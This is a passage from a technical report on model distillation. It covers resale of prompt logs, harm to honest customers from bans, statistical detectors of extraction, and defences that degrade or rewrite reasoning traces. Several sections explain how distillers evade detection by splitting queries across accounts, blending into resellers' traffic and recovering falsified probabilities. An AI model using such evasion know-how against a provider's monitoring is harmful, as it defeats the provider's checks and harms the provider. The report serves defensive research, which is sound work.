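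The resellers earn part of their income by selling logs of their customers' prompts and answers to companies that train models. Because the logs come from people doing real work at an ordinary pace, each account can stay well under its rate limit while the reseller assembles a large training set. The customers' fees also help pay for the accounts, so the distiller doesn't bear their full cost. However, some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly send requests to a cheaper one, so a buyer of the logs may be training on the wrong model's answers.

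Uren concludes that government disruption will have limited effect because the market is profitable and will adapt to anything short of an outright ban. Disruption probably won't stop people in China from getting access. But a provider has the more modest aim of making millions of exchanges expensive, and higher account costs can help even if the resellers survive.

### What honest users lose

Toner told the Senate that many measures against distillation are likely to also flag legitimate activity, and warned against policies that restrict how American companies can sell their products. Academic researchers are particularly at risk of being flagged, because a project like s1 involves sending tens of thousands of similar questions in a short time.

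Identity checks exclude people for reasons unrelated to distillation. Anthropic does not accept student cards, digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. It lets customers try again after a blurry photograph, whereas OpenAI at one point did not. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a developer who failed verification because the system misread the language of a document, and who learned that support staff could not allow a second attempt. The developer could still use the existing models. Customers who pass the check may still lack access to some OpenAI products and models, which require a separate review.

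Mass bans do more damage, because people lose work they have already done. On 8 November 2026, large numbers of ChatGPT users found their accounts closed. Some were paying $200 a month, and some had received no warning, according to *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经. 机器之心 gathered users' own reports, which most often mentioned resold and shared accounts. Others involved student accounts, accounts from countries with lower prices, such as Turkey and Egypt, and people who said only they had used their accounts. 机器之心 treated the link to distillation as speculation, and banned resellers have a reason to claim innocence. But if 1% of 20,000 weekly bans were mistaken, 200 honest customers would lose access each week.

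Small companies that build tools on several models have to meet each provider's requirements separately, and under OpenAI's new policy they may need approval before they can offer its models. A large software company has lawyers and an account manager to handle this. Regional bans fall hardest on users who cannot honestly pass an eligibility check, such as a student in Shanghai or a European company whose majority owner is Chinese. Some of them turn to resellers, and their homework and code end up in the logs that distillers buy.

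## Detecting a campaign among ordinary customers

A single distillation query looks like an ordinary customer's query, so a provider has to examine many queries together. It can look for patterns in what one account sends, for links between accounts, and for the same activity at other companies. Honest customers vastly outnumber distillers, so even a test that is rarely wrong can flag more honest accounts than distillers' accounts.

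### One account at a time

Researchers designed several early detectors for image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "stop sign". Attackers often had few suitable pictures, so they made more by altering each one by a fixed step and asking the classifier to label the result. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked for traces of this method. For each new picture from an account, they measured the distance to the most similar earlier picture with the same label. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, while fixed steps produce spikes at a few values. Once an account has sent about 100 queries, PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to its distances $d_i$:

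$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar d$ is their average, and the constants $a_i$ make $W$ close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. A low $W$ raises an alarm.

On handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms among the simulated honest customers. On traffic signs, the threshold that avoided false alarms missed one attack. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms on a simulated self-driving car that sent 30 photographs of each sign as it approached.

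PRADA works much less well when the attacker sends natural pictures. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on attackers who used pictures from another collection. With the threshold set to pass 95% of honest queries, more than 95% of malicious queries also passed in three of the five standard tests.

Their own detector keeps each account's last 16 or 32 queries and measures how far these lie from the classifier's training data. For every label $c$ among them, it compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the classifier's internal features for the account's pictures ($a$) with those for the training pictures ($r$):

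$$d_c=\|\mu_c^r-\mu_c^a\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c^r+\Sigma_c^a-2\left(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by how often each label occurs. A threshold that let 95% of honest queries pass let through at most 5.83% of malicious ones, and in some tests none. But that threshold flags one honest query in twenty, and D-ADD answers flagged queries with a random label. For the complete defence, Mei and colleagues chose a more lenient threshold, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points on pictures like those they had trained on.

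D-ADD relies on the assumption that honest queries resemble the training data more than malicious ones do. This is plausible for a classifier that recognises 17 kinds of flower, but a language model is trained on much of the internet, so a distiller's algebra problem fits the training data as well as a student's does.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, instead measured how much of a classifier an account had already explored. They placed the training pictures for each label on a two-dimensional map and drew a circle around their centre, with a radius $\bar d$ equal to the pictures' average distance from it. Each new query that lands inside the circle, away from earlier ones, adds a small disc of radius $r$. The covered share is

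$$\frac{r^2}{\bar d^{\,2}}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where the weight $s_i$ rises from 0.5 at the edge to 0.92 at the centre. For queries that land outside the circle, QUEEN always distorts the probabilities it returns, though it keeps the top label the same. Inside the circle it answers honestly until the covered share passes a threshold (0.2 in the main tests). It then starts to return false probabilities designed to push a student's training in the wrong direction.

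On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a student model trained on QUEEN's outputs scored 10%, which is chance level, compared with 87% without the defence. But an attacker who first estimated the original probabilities from the falsified ones still reached 84%. The defence also lowered the protected classifier's own accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%, so honest users lost 2.7 points, nearly as much as the 3 points lost by the best attacker. Queries that cover much of a classifier's range are also an ambiguous sign of an attack, because a museum labelling its whole collection would send them too.

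### Comparing text with normal traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turned to language models. They convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compare a window of incoming queries with samples of past honest ones. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity measure $k$ that is near 1 for close embeddings and near 0 for distant ones:

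$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y')-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y)$$

The $x$ are incoming queries and the $y$ are honest ones. If both sets contain the same mix of subjects, queries resemble the other set as much as their own, and the score is close to zero. If the incoming queries are fifteen hundred algebra problems and the honest ones are a mixture of recipes, code and cover letters, the score is large because the algebra problems resemble one another far more than they resemble the mixture. The provider sets the alarm at the 95th percentile of the scores it gets by comparing honest batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

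The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, sentences from Wikipedia and templated questions from a reading test called SQuAD. The honest queries came from real chats and from standard datasets such as film reviews. In windows of 1,500 queries, the detector caught every window that contained only attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of the honest ones. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59% of those in which 5% were. PRADA, run in its original form on text, did about as well as chance, flagging 51.6% of honest customers and 49% of attackers.

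An attacker can choose queries that look more like normal traffic. In one test this reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. A more practical problem is that a provider can't be sure the past customers in its sample of honest traffic were honest. When Liu and colleagues added enough attack queries to make up 5% of the sample, the false alarm rate on honest windows rose to 62.7%.

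The good results also depend on attack queries being unusual. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran the same statistic on batches of 50 queries. It detected all 20 batches from a method that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but none of the 20 from a method that takes its prompts from a fixed collection, four-fifths of which were real users' chat prompts. Larger batches might have helped, but no test on prompts alone can identify a distiller whose prompts have the same distribution as everyone else's. A distiller can get such prompts by buying a reseller's logs.

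### Linking accounts

A distiller can also weaken these tests by dividing its queries among many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a distiller with $K$ accounts that each send $T$ queries. The distiller collects $KT$ examples, but a test on one account can use only $T$ of them. If the s1 team had divided its 59,029 questions evenly among 1,000 accounts, each would have sent about 59, too few for PRADA to begin.

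D-ADD needs far fewer queries, and Mei and colleagues argue that evading it would take thousands of accounts, but real distillers have that many. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign had sent 16 queries before stopping, together they would have collected 400,000 answers, nearly seven times as many as the s1 team did.

The accounts in Anthropic's first three campaigns averaged 667 exchanges, and those in the Alibaba campaign 1,152, so a typical account never filled a 1,500-query window. A shorter window still works on an account that only distils, but it fails on one that also carries ordinary requests, as reseller accounts do. When a tenth of the queries in a 100-query window were attacks, the MMD detector caught only 4.8%.

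A provider can combine several accounts' queries into a longer window, but it has to choose the right accounts. Suppose 24,000 of 10 million accounts are fraudulent and all accounts are equally busy. In a window drawn from accounts at random, 0.24% of the queries would come from fraudulent accounts, far below the level at which the detector already misses two windows in five. If the provider finds accounts that belong together before testing their combined queries, the share could be close to 100%.

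Payment details are a good first check because they don't depend on what the customer asks. One card paying for 200 supposedly unrelated people is suspicious, although an employer might also pay for 200 staff. Timing can provide further evidence. Anthropic interpreted DeepSeek's synchronised traffic as load balancing, which means dividing work among accounts so that it runs faster and continues if one fails. But many companies schedule jobs on the hour, so accounts that start at the same time may be unrelated.

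Prompts can also link accounts. A distiller usually generates them with software, so thousands of requests share the same structure even when their subjects differ. Anthropic also looks for large volumes of requests concentrated in a few areas that are valuable for training, and for requests designed to obtain reasoning traces. It has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems, which recognise an operator by its habits whatever name is on the account, but it gave no error rates when it announced them. Fingerprinting is particularly useful after a ban because it can identify a replacement account that continues the same work. Anthropic says that reseller networks replace each banned account with a new one.

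Distillers can use separate payment cards, add random delays and have another model reword their templates. Hiding the subject of their queries is more expensive, because they need answers on that subject. To keep extraction to a twentieth of its traffic, a distiller must pay for 19 irrelevant queries for every useful one. A reseller avoids this cost because its ordinary customers supply the irrelevant queries and pay for them.

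### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which are fraudulent, as many as Anthropic found in its first three campaigns. A detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so only about 19% of the flagged accounts are guilty. In general, the guilty share is

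$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of all accounts that are fraudulent, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. Because $\pi$ is so small, the result depends mostly on $f$.

| False alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,760 | 19% |
| 0.3% | 29,928 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 9,976 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 998 | 96% |

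The second row uses the MMD detector's false alarm rate, which is very good by the standards of this research. At that rate, the detector would still flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on about six false alarms in 2,100 honest windows. To be reasonably confident that a rate is below 0.01%, a provider would need to test about 30,000 honest windows without a false alarm.

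Repeated testing increases the number of honest accounts flagged by mistake. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.01% per test, run weekly on 10 million honest accounts, would flag about 52,000 of them over a year if its mistakes were independent.

A second kind of evidence can greatly reduce false alarms. If the provider requires two independent signals, each with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags 21,660 fraudulent accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. That is almost as good as a single detector with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, which would be much harder to build. But the signals have to be independent. Repeated templates and narrow topics often occur together in honest work, so checking for both adds little to checking for one. A shared payment card and a repeated template are a better combination, because a customer with an innocent reason for one is less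 likely to have the other.

### Sharing indicators between companies

A distiller that divides its queries evenly among three providers looks a third as large to each of them. Its software may also switch to another company when one blocks it, so a campaign that seems to the first company to have ended continues at the second. For this reason, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to correlate their records. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.

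An indicator is a detail that helps another company recognise the same operator, such as an internet address, a payment identifier or the structure of a prompt. Indicators are useful mainly because they narrow the search. In the example, about one in 400 of all accounts is fraudulent, and about 19% of the accounts flagged by the detector with a 1% false alarm rate are fraudulent. If one in ten accounts that match a shared indicator is fraudulent, that share rises to about 91% when the detector is applied only to those accounts.

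Some indicators, such as internet addresses, are unreliable, because thousands of students may share a university's address and resellers can change theirs in minutes. If a company wrongly adds a customer to a shared list, several others may reject that customer without seeing the original evidence. Companies therefore need to state how sure they are of each indicator and when it expires, and to withdraw it if the customer successfully appeals. Competition law also limits what rivals can tell each other about their customers.

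### What to do about a flagged account

At a false alarm rate of 1%, any automatic action by the provider affects more than four honest customers for each distiller. The provider should therefore start with measures that honest customers can resolve, such as a request for identity documents. Most honest customers can comply, so failing to do so is some further evidence of distillation. Honest customers without acceptable documents need another way to respond, such as explaining their project to a member of staff.

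Slowing an account down is also reasonable when the evidence is weak, as long as the delay is short. It reduces what a distiller can collect while the provider investigates, and an ordinary customer whose overnight job finishes at noon is usually only inconvenienced. For a hospital or a customer-service line that needs immediate answers, the same delay could have the same effect as a ban.

The agencies recommend altering answers subtly, but the research systems alter them more. D-ADD returns random answers, and Juuti and colleagues suggested returning the classifier's second or third choice. An honest customer may never find out that the answers were altered. A programmer could spend days looking for a bug that the provider introduced on purpose, and couldn't appeal without being told about it. A provider therefore needs stronger evidence to make answers wrong or noticeably worse than to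 delay them or check a customer's identity. It arguably needs stronger evidence than it would for a ban, because the customer at least knows about a ban.

A ban is appropriate for accounts that several independent signals connect to a known campaign. Even then, the provider may prefer to watch an account for a few days first, because it may reveal the others and a ban would warn the distiller. During that time, the distiller can continue collecting answers.

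### Who gets flagged, and who reads the prompts

Honest customers are most at risk of being mistaken for distillers when their work resembles distillation. Evaluators, who measure what models can do, send thousands of test questions in one format. Like MiniMax, they also rush to each new model on launch day. One of the four attacks in Liu, Guo and Dong's experiments used templated SQuAD questions, and an evaluator running SQuAD would send very similar queries. If the provider secretly altered the answers, the evaluator would publish wrong results about the model, possibly including results about its safety.

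Ordinary customers can send queries that resemble a distillation campaign. A bank generating synthetic data to test its software might request 50,000 invented customer complaints, using one template with different names and products. From the prompts alone, the provider can't tell whether the complaints will be used to test software or train a rival model. A school can trigger several detection signals when 200 pupils submit the same algebra problem from the same IP address within five minutes.

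Providers could let such customers register their projects in advance and exempt them from some checks. But distillers would apply too, as the abuse of Anthropic's research and education programmes suggests. An exemption is safer if it covers a stated volume and subject for a limited time.

Detection also intrudes on customers' privacy, because their prompts include medical questions, unpublished code and legal drafts. PRADA needs to store some of each customer's queries. D-ADD keeps only numerical features, about 64 kilobytes per account, and the MMD detector can work from embeddings. These are less revealing than the full text, but an embedding still shows roughly what a query was about, which is why it is useful for detection. Linking accounts can also connect a person's work with their private life, which they may have opened separate accounts to keep apart.

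A provider can limit the intrusion on customers' privacy by checking payments and timing first, automatically comparing prompts only for accounts that those checks link, and having staff read prompts only as the last step. The order matters because of false alarms. In the example, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, staff who read the prompts of every flagged account would read those of almost 100,000 honest customers to find 22,800 fraudulent accounts.

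## Making answers less useful for training

A provider that can't tell which customers are distillers can still limit what distillers get, most simply by sending less information to every customer. Anti-distillation methods change a model's outputs so that they make poor training data but remain useful to customers.

### Returning less

An API can return the probability of each token along with the text, which gives a distiller more to train on. Honest customers use these probabilities too. For example, a company that sorts its email with a language model can pass a message to an employee when the model gave its chosen label a probability of only 55%. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, write that distillation gives providers an incentive to hide these probabilities and to summarise reasoning traces.

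*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries are already a common defence, and Google shows them to Gemini users. But a summary can introduce errors or leave out a key step, making it harder for customers to check an answer.

Withholding all the reasoning can be very effective. Ma and colleagues trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a larger model's solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The student scored 74.9% after training on full reasoning traces and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. As in Jiang's similar experiment, part of the gap may come from the student learning to skip the reasoning. However, few people would pay for a tutor or a programming assistant that returned bare answers, and any explanation the provider includes gives the distiller some reasoning to train on.

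### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues designed antidistillation sampling so that providers could keep showing customers the full trace. As the teacher picks each token, the method favours tokens that are plausible for the teacher but would make a student worse if it trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It also needs a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the proxy does at the ability it wants to protect, such as how little probability the proxy gives to correct solutions of mathematics problems. Write $\theta$ for the proxy's weights, $p_\theta$ for its probabilities, and $c$ for the prompt and the text so far. If the proxy took one small training step, of size $\eta$, on a token $x$, its loss would change by

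$$\Delta(x\mid c)=\ell\big(\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big)-\ell(\theta)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that learning from $x$ harms the proxy.

Computing this directly would take far too long. For every token the teacher wrote, the provider would need a trial training step and a full evaluation for each entry in the vocabulary. But as the steps get smaller, the change divided by $\eta$ approaches the inner product of two gradients:

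$$\frac{\Delta(x\mid c)}{\eta}\;\to\;\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big\rangle$$

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. The inner product of two gradients measures how far they agree, and it does not depend on their order. The provider can therefore work out how moving the weights towards a higher loss would change the probability of $x$, instead of how training on $x$ would change the loss.

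That takes only one altered copy of the proxy, which the provider makes in advance by moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$. The copy is slightly worse at mathematics. At each position, the provider runs both versions and estimates the harm for all tokens at once:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(x\mid c)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x\mid c)-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

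A token gets a high score if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the original does. The teacher then samples from

$$\tilde p(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x\mid c)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\widehat{\Delta}(x\mid c)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's usual probability, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. When the weight $\lambda$ is zero, the teacher writes as usual. Raising it does more harm to students but also costs the teacher more accuracy.

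In the earlier problem of counting the integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, the teacher has subtracted 499 and 199 from 999 and should now add back 99. Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, with $\tau=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | "plus" | "Wait" | "fiber" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's usual probability | 70% | 29% | 1% |
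| Proxy's probability | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Worse copy's probability | 59.4% | 38.54% | 2.06% |
| Estimated harm $\widehat{\Delta}$ | −1.01 | 1.41 | 2.96 |
| Teacher's new probability, $\lambda=0.5$ | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| Teacher's new probability, $\lambda=2$ | 1% | 56% | 43% |

For "plus", the estimated harm is $(\ln 0.594-\ln 0.6)/0.01$, or about −1.01. With $\lambda=0.5$, its weight is $0.70\times e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.42. The other two tokens have weights of 0.59 and 0.04, and dividing each of the three weights by their total gives the new probabilities. The teacher will now probably express hesitation before the next step, which does a reader little harm. With $\lambda=2$, it writes "fiber" more than 40% of the time.

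Savani and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different model family. At one setting, the teacher still got 70% of problems right, but training on its traces made the student worse than before. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random in general, had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which the teacher lost about 20 points and the student about 40.

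Customers would notice a 20-point drop, and they would also notice odd text in the reasoning traces. At a mild setting, where the teacher scored 82%, the reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet was easy to follow, apart from a slip or two, until the answer called her "Stingy Betty". At a stronger setting, where the teacher scored 71%, a trace about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated several times, followed by an apology for being able to provide only XML-RPC requests, which programs use to call one another. The trace still went on to solve the problem correctly, so a test that checks only final answers would count it as a success.

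The method also makes the model slower to run. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a batch of 64 prompts took 89 seconds, compared with 26 for the undefended teacher, and that peak memory use nearly doubled. Its figures also imply that the defended outputs were almost twice as long, so a customer who pays by the token would pay about twice as much for a worse product.

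### Training the defence into the model

Much of this extra computation comes from running the proxy for every token. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses proxies only during training. It retrains just the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. It trains this layer to reproduce correct solutions and to move its probabilities away from a proxy student's. The second aim applies only to the reasoning, so that the final answers stay accurate.

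After retraining on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 1.5 points on that test and 0.8 on MATH, but lost 2.4 on a set of science questions. A Gemma student with a billion weights scored 22.7 points lower on GSM8K and 39 points lower on common-sense questions, although the retraining had used only mathematics. It is hard to say how much protection this provides, because Li and colleagues describe the comparison student in one place as trained on the undefended teacher's answers and in another as not distilled at all. If they mean the former, a student that scored 20 points lower may still have gained something from the defended teacher.

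DOGe is also sensitive to its settings. When Li and colleagues made the second aim about three times as strong, the teacher's and student's scores both fell to near zero. At the normal strength, a typical trace contained extra doubts and repeated checks, and in rare bad cases the trace mixed languages and made no sense before reaching the right answer. Hartman and colleagues object that retraining on a narrow set of problems can make a model forget other skills, which would be a serious risk for a provider with millions of customers. But the retrained layer is small, so a provider could also keep the original and switch between the two.

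Dao and colleagues leave the whole teacher unchanged and add a small adapter, which they call CALA. If $z$ stands for the teacher's token scores, $h$ for its internal state and $A$ for the adapter, the provider serves

$$z+\delta A(h),\qquad 0\le\delta\le 1$$

and can change the strength $\delta$ at any time without retraining. To train the adapter, they temporarily move a proxy's weights in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's traces. The adapter then learns to favour the tokens this worse proxy prefers, especially at positions where the proxy is unsure. Two other terms keep the output close to the teacher's normal predictions. When these terms pull against the defence, the training procedure gives the defence more weight so that they don't cancel it.

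CALA took 31.5 seconds per batch and used hardly any extra memory. Dao and colleagues used the same teacher and student models as Savani and colleagues. With the teacher's GSM8K accuracy at 79–80%, the student reached 47.7% under CALA and 50.8% under antidistillation sampling. With the teacher at 89.7%, close to its normal level, the student reached 55.5% under CALA. Ma and colleagues got 57.7% with the same two models and no defence, in a similar set-up. CALA therefore seems to give little protection to a provider that won't give up accuracy.

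Dao and colleagues also had the reasoning checked without revealing which method produced it. The reasoning was valid throughout in 36 of 50 CALA traces and 31 of 50 traces from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be chance. The check did not include undefended traces, so it is unclear how many of the flaws came from the defences. They warn that such methods can reduce readability and users' trust.

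### Rewriting or cutting the finished trace

Ma and colleagues let the teacher model solve the problem normally, then have a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite the reasoning. At first they told the second model only to make the trace unhelpful for distillation and keep the final answer. They then had another model propose new instructions, trained proxy student models on the rewritten traces, and kept the instructions that lowered the students' performance most. The most effective instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

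The table shows three students' scores on GSM8K after training on different versions of the teacher's output.

| Student | Full traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The rewriting lowered the Qwen student's score by 61.3 points, while the accuracy of the teacher's answers rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH. But the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model, and the much larger rewriter corrected its mistakes. A company defending its best model has no stronger model to rewrite its answers. The more relevant test used gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter. The teacher's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 93.3% compared with 93.5%, while the Llama-3.2-3B student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. Rewriting reduces the teacher's accuracy far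 less than antidistillation sampling does.

It is unclear why the rewriting works. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to use the same obscure style from the start, students learned almost as well as from normal traces, so difficult vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues think the teacher has to reason well first and the rewriter then has to degrade the result. Rewriting can also plant a watermark in the trace.

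On GSM8K, sending no reasoning at all hurt every student model slightly more than sending rewritten reasoning, so the case for rewriting depends on how useful the new version is to the customer. An AI judge rated the quality of the rewritten traces at 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals, 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe. But an AI judge has no trouble with technical vocabulary, while a pupil who wants to know why the answer is 400 might have a lot, since the instruction was to make the text hard for people like them.

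Hartman and colleagues were more concerned with whether the distiller would notice the tampering. Someone who spots garbled traces can discard them and train on the rest. Their method, TARS, therefore deletes whole sentences and leaves the others unchanged. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the reasoning that follows. It finds them using the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on at each point. Some heads repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, and TARS gives these sentences high scores. It deletes expressions of doubt first, then plans, then self-checks, and never alters the final answer.

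The teacher's measured accuracy therefore can't change. It stayed at 54.7% on MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K however many sentences TARS removed. In tests with several small student models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, student accuracy fell further as TARS deleted more sentences. An AI judge rated the quality of the original MATH traces at 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.34 after up to five deletions and 2.56 after up to thirty. GSM8K solutions are shorter and lost quality faster, falling from 4.89 to 3.12 after up to ten deletions.

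Whether the cuts stay hidden depends on how the distiller checks. With five deletions, the wording stayed much closer to the original than under antidistillation sampling, but the gaps made the text harder for another language model to predict. Perplexity, the usual measure of this, rose by 24% on MATH, compared with 2–7% for antidistillation sampling.

TARS also removes from the trace information that honest customers need. A customer who reads "Wait, I made a mistake" knows which step to check. Without such sentences, the model looks more certain than it was. The final answer is still the model's own, but the customer is less able to judge whether to rely on it.

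### Sharing randomness between accounts

Diao and colleagues don't alter the teacher's probabilities or its text at all. When a model samples a token, it uses random numbers that the software generates from a starting value called a seed. The same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer. In lossless anti-distillation sampling, the provider sorts prompts by meaning into groups, or buckets, and counts how many prompts each account has sent in each one. It then computes the seed from the bucket $i$ and the account's count $a_i$:

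$$s=F(i,a_i)$$

where $F$ is a secret function that never gives two different inputs the same seed.

Suppose a distiller sends one algebra problem from ten accounts, as each account's first question in that bucket. All ten get the same solution. Without the defence, they would have received ten different solutions, which are more useful as training data. If one account asks ten times, its count rises each time, so the solutions vary as usual.

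The method is lossless for anyone with a single account, because each answer has exactly the same probability as it would without the defence and the account's answers remain independent of one another. However, the answers a distiller collects are no longer independent across accounts. In the simplest case, which ignores prompts, $K$ accounts that each send $T$ queries provide no more information than one account. The bound on the gap between a student's performance in training and on new data then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$, so with 100 accounts it is ten times as large as it would be without the defence. With real prompts, the benefit depends on the distiller's questions falling into far fewer buckets than it has accounts.

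Diao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger teacher than the other groups used. Training on its solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 43.6% to 73.4% without the defence, but only to 62.7% with it. Training on its code raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a programming test from 56.7% to 72% without the defence, but only to 65.2% with it. Across five such comparisons, the defence removed between 19% and 44% of the student's gain, but every student still ended up much better than it started.

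The experiments also favoured the defence, because the simulated distiller sent each problem in ten different wordings. The s1 team sent each of its 59,029 questions once, so it would have had far fewer repeated solutions to lose. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens as questions become more varied, and that a distiller could try to send similar questions through the same account.

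Some honest users would also notice the defence. Diao and colleagues mention academic evaluators who use many accounts, and recommend giving them access without shared seeds. If 200 pupils in a class each pasted in the same homework problem, each would get a normal answer, but the teacher could receive 200 identical solutions and suspect copying.

### Altering answers only for suspects

A provider can avoid most of the harm to customers by applying a defence only to accounts it suspects. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their September 2026 advisory, which tells American AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that distillers gain less from the answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the advice covers "high-confidence" malicious requests and that providers would not tell users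 about the changes.

With the earlier detector's 1% false alarm rate, about four in five of the suspected distillers who received worse answers would be honest customers. Waiting for high-confidence evidence would spare most of them, but real distillers would collect good answers in the meantime.

The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on the method. Under antidistillation sampling at the strength that stopped the student model from learning, a customer who asked 100 mathematics questions would get about 20 more wrong answers. Rewriting and TARS are much safer because they are designed to leave the final answer unchanged, but a nurse checking a dose calculation also needs to follow the working.

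It is also difficult to make the changes both subtle and effective. The settings of antidistillation sampling that harmed student models most produced obviously broken traces, and the agencies write that Chinese companies check answers for signs of tampering. CALA was less conspicuous, but it barely affected the student when the teacher stayed near its normal accuracy.

Secret changes also carry a commercial risk. Toner told the Senate that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive. Once customers know that a provider sometimes degrades answers in secret, they can't tell whether a bad answer is an ordinary mistake or a sign that the provider has flagged them. A provider could reduce this problem by promising in its terms of service never to alter final answers or code, and by confining any changes to the reasoning. But distillers would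 read the same terms and know that the final answers were safe to train on.

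## Testing whether altered answers stop a determined distiller

Researchers who propose an anti-distillation method usually test it against a distiller who sends each prompt once and trains on the answers as received. A company that has paid for millions of answers can do more. In 2026, several groups tested the defences against more capable distillers and found that they gave much less protection.

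### What to measure

Jiang uses two ratios. Distillation effectiveness (DE) compares a student trained on protected answers with one trained on clean answers. Distillation cost (DC) is the share of its own score that the teacher loses to the defence. For a benchmark $b$ with score $S_b$,

$$\mathrm{DE}_b=\frac{S_b(\text{student, protected})}{S_b(\text{student, clean})},\qquad \mathrm{DC}_b=1-\frac{S_b(\text{teacher, protected})}{S_b(\text{teacher, clean})}$$

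A provider wants both to be low. But the first ratio ignores what the student could do before it saw any answers. In Diao and colleagues' experiment with shared randomness, Llama-3.1-8B started at 43.6% and reached 73.4% without the defence and 62.7% with it. Its DE is 0.85, which looks like weak protection. The share of the student's gain that the defence removed gives a better idea:

$$\frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{protected}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{before}}}=\frac{73.4-62.7}{73.4-43.6}\approx 36\%$$

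If clean answers barely improve the student, this fraction's denominator is close to zero and the test can't show whether the defence works.

A third measure is how many extra queries and how much extra computing and staff time the distiller needs to train a student as good as one trained on unaltered answers. Few studies report it.

### Describing the distiller

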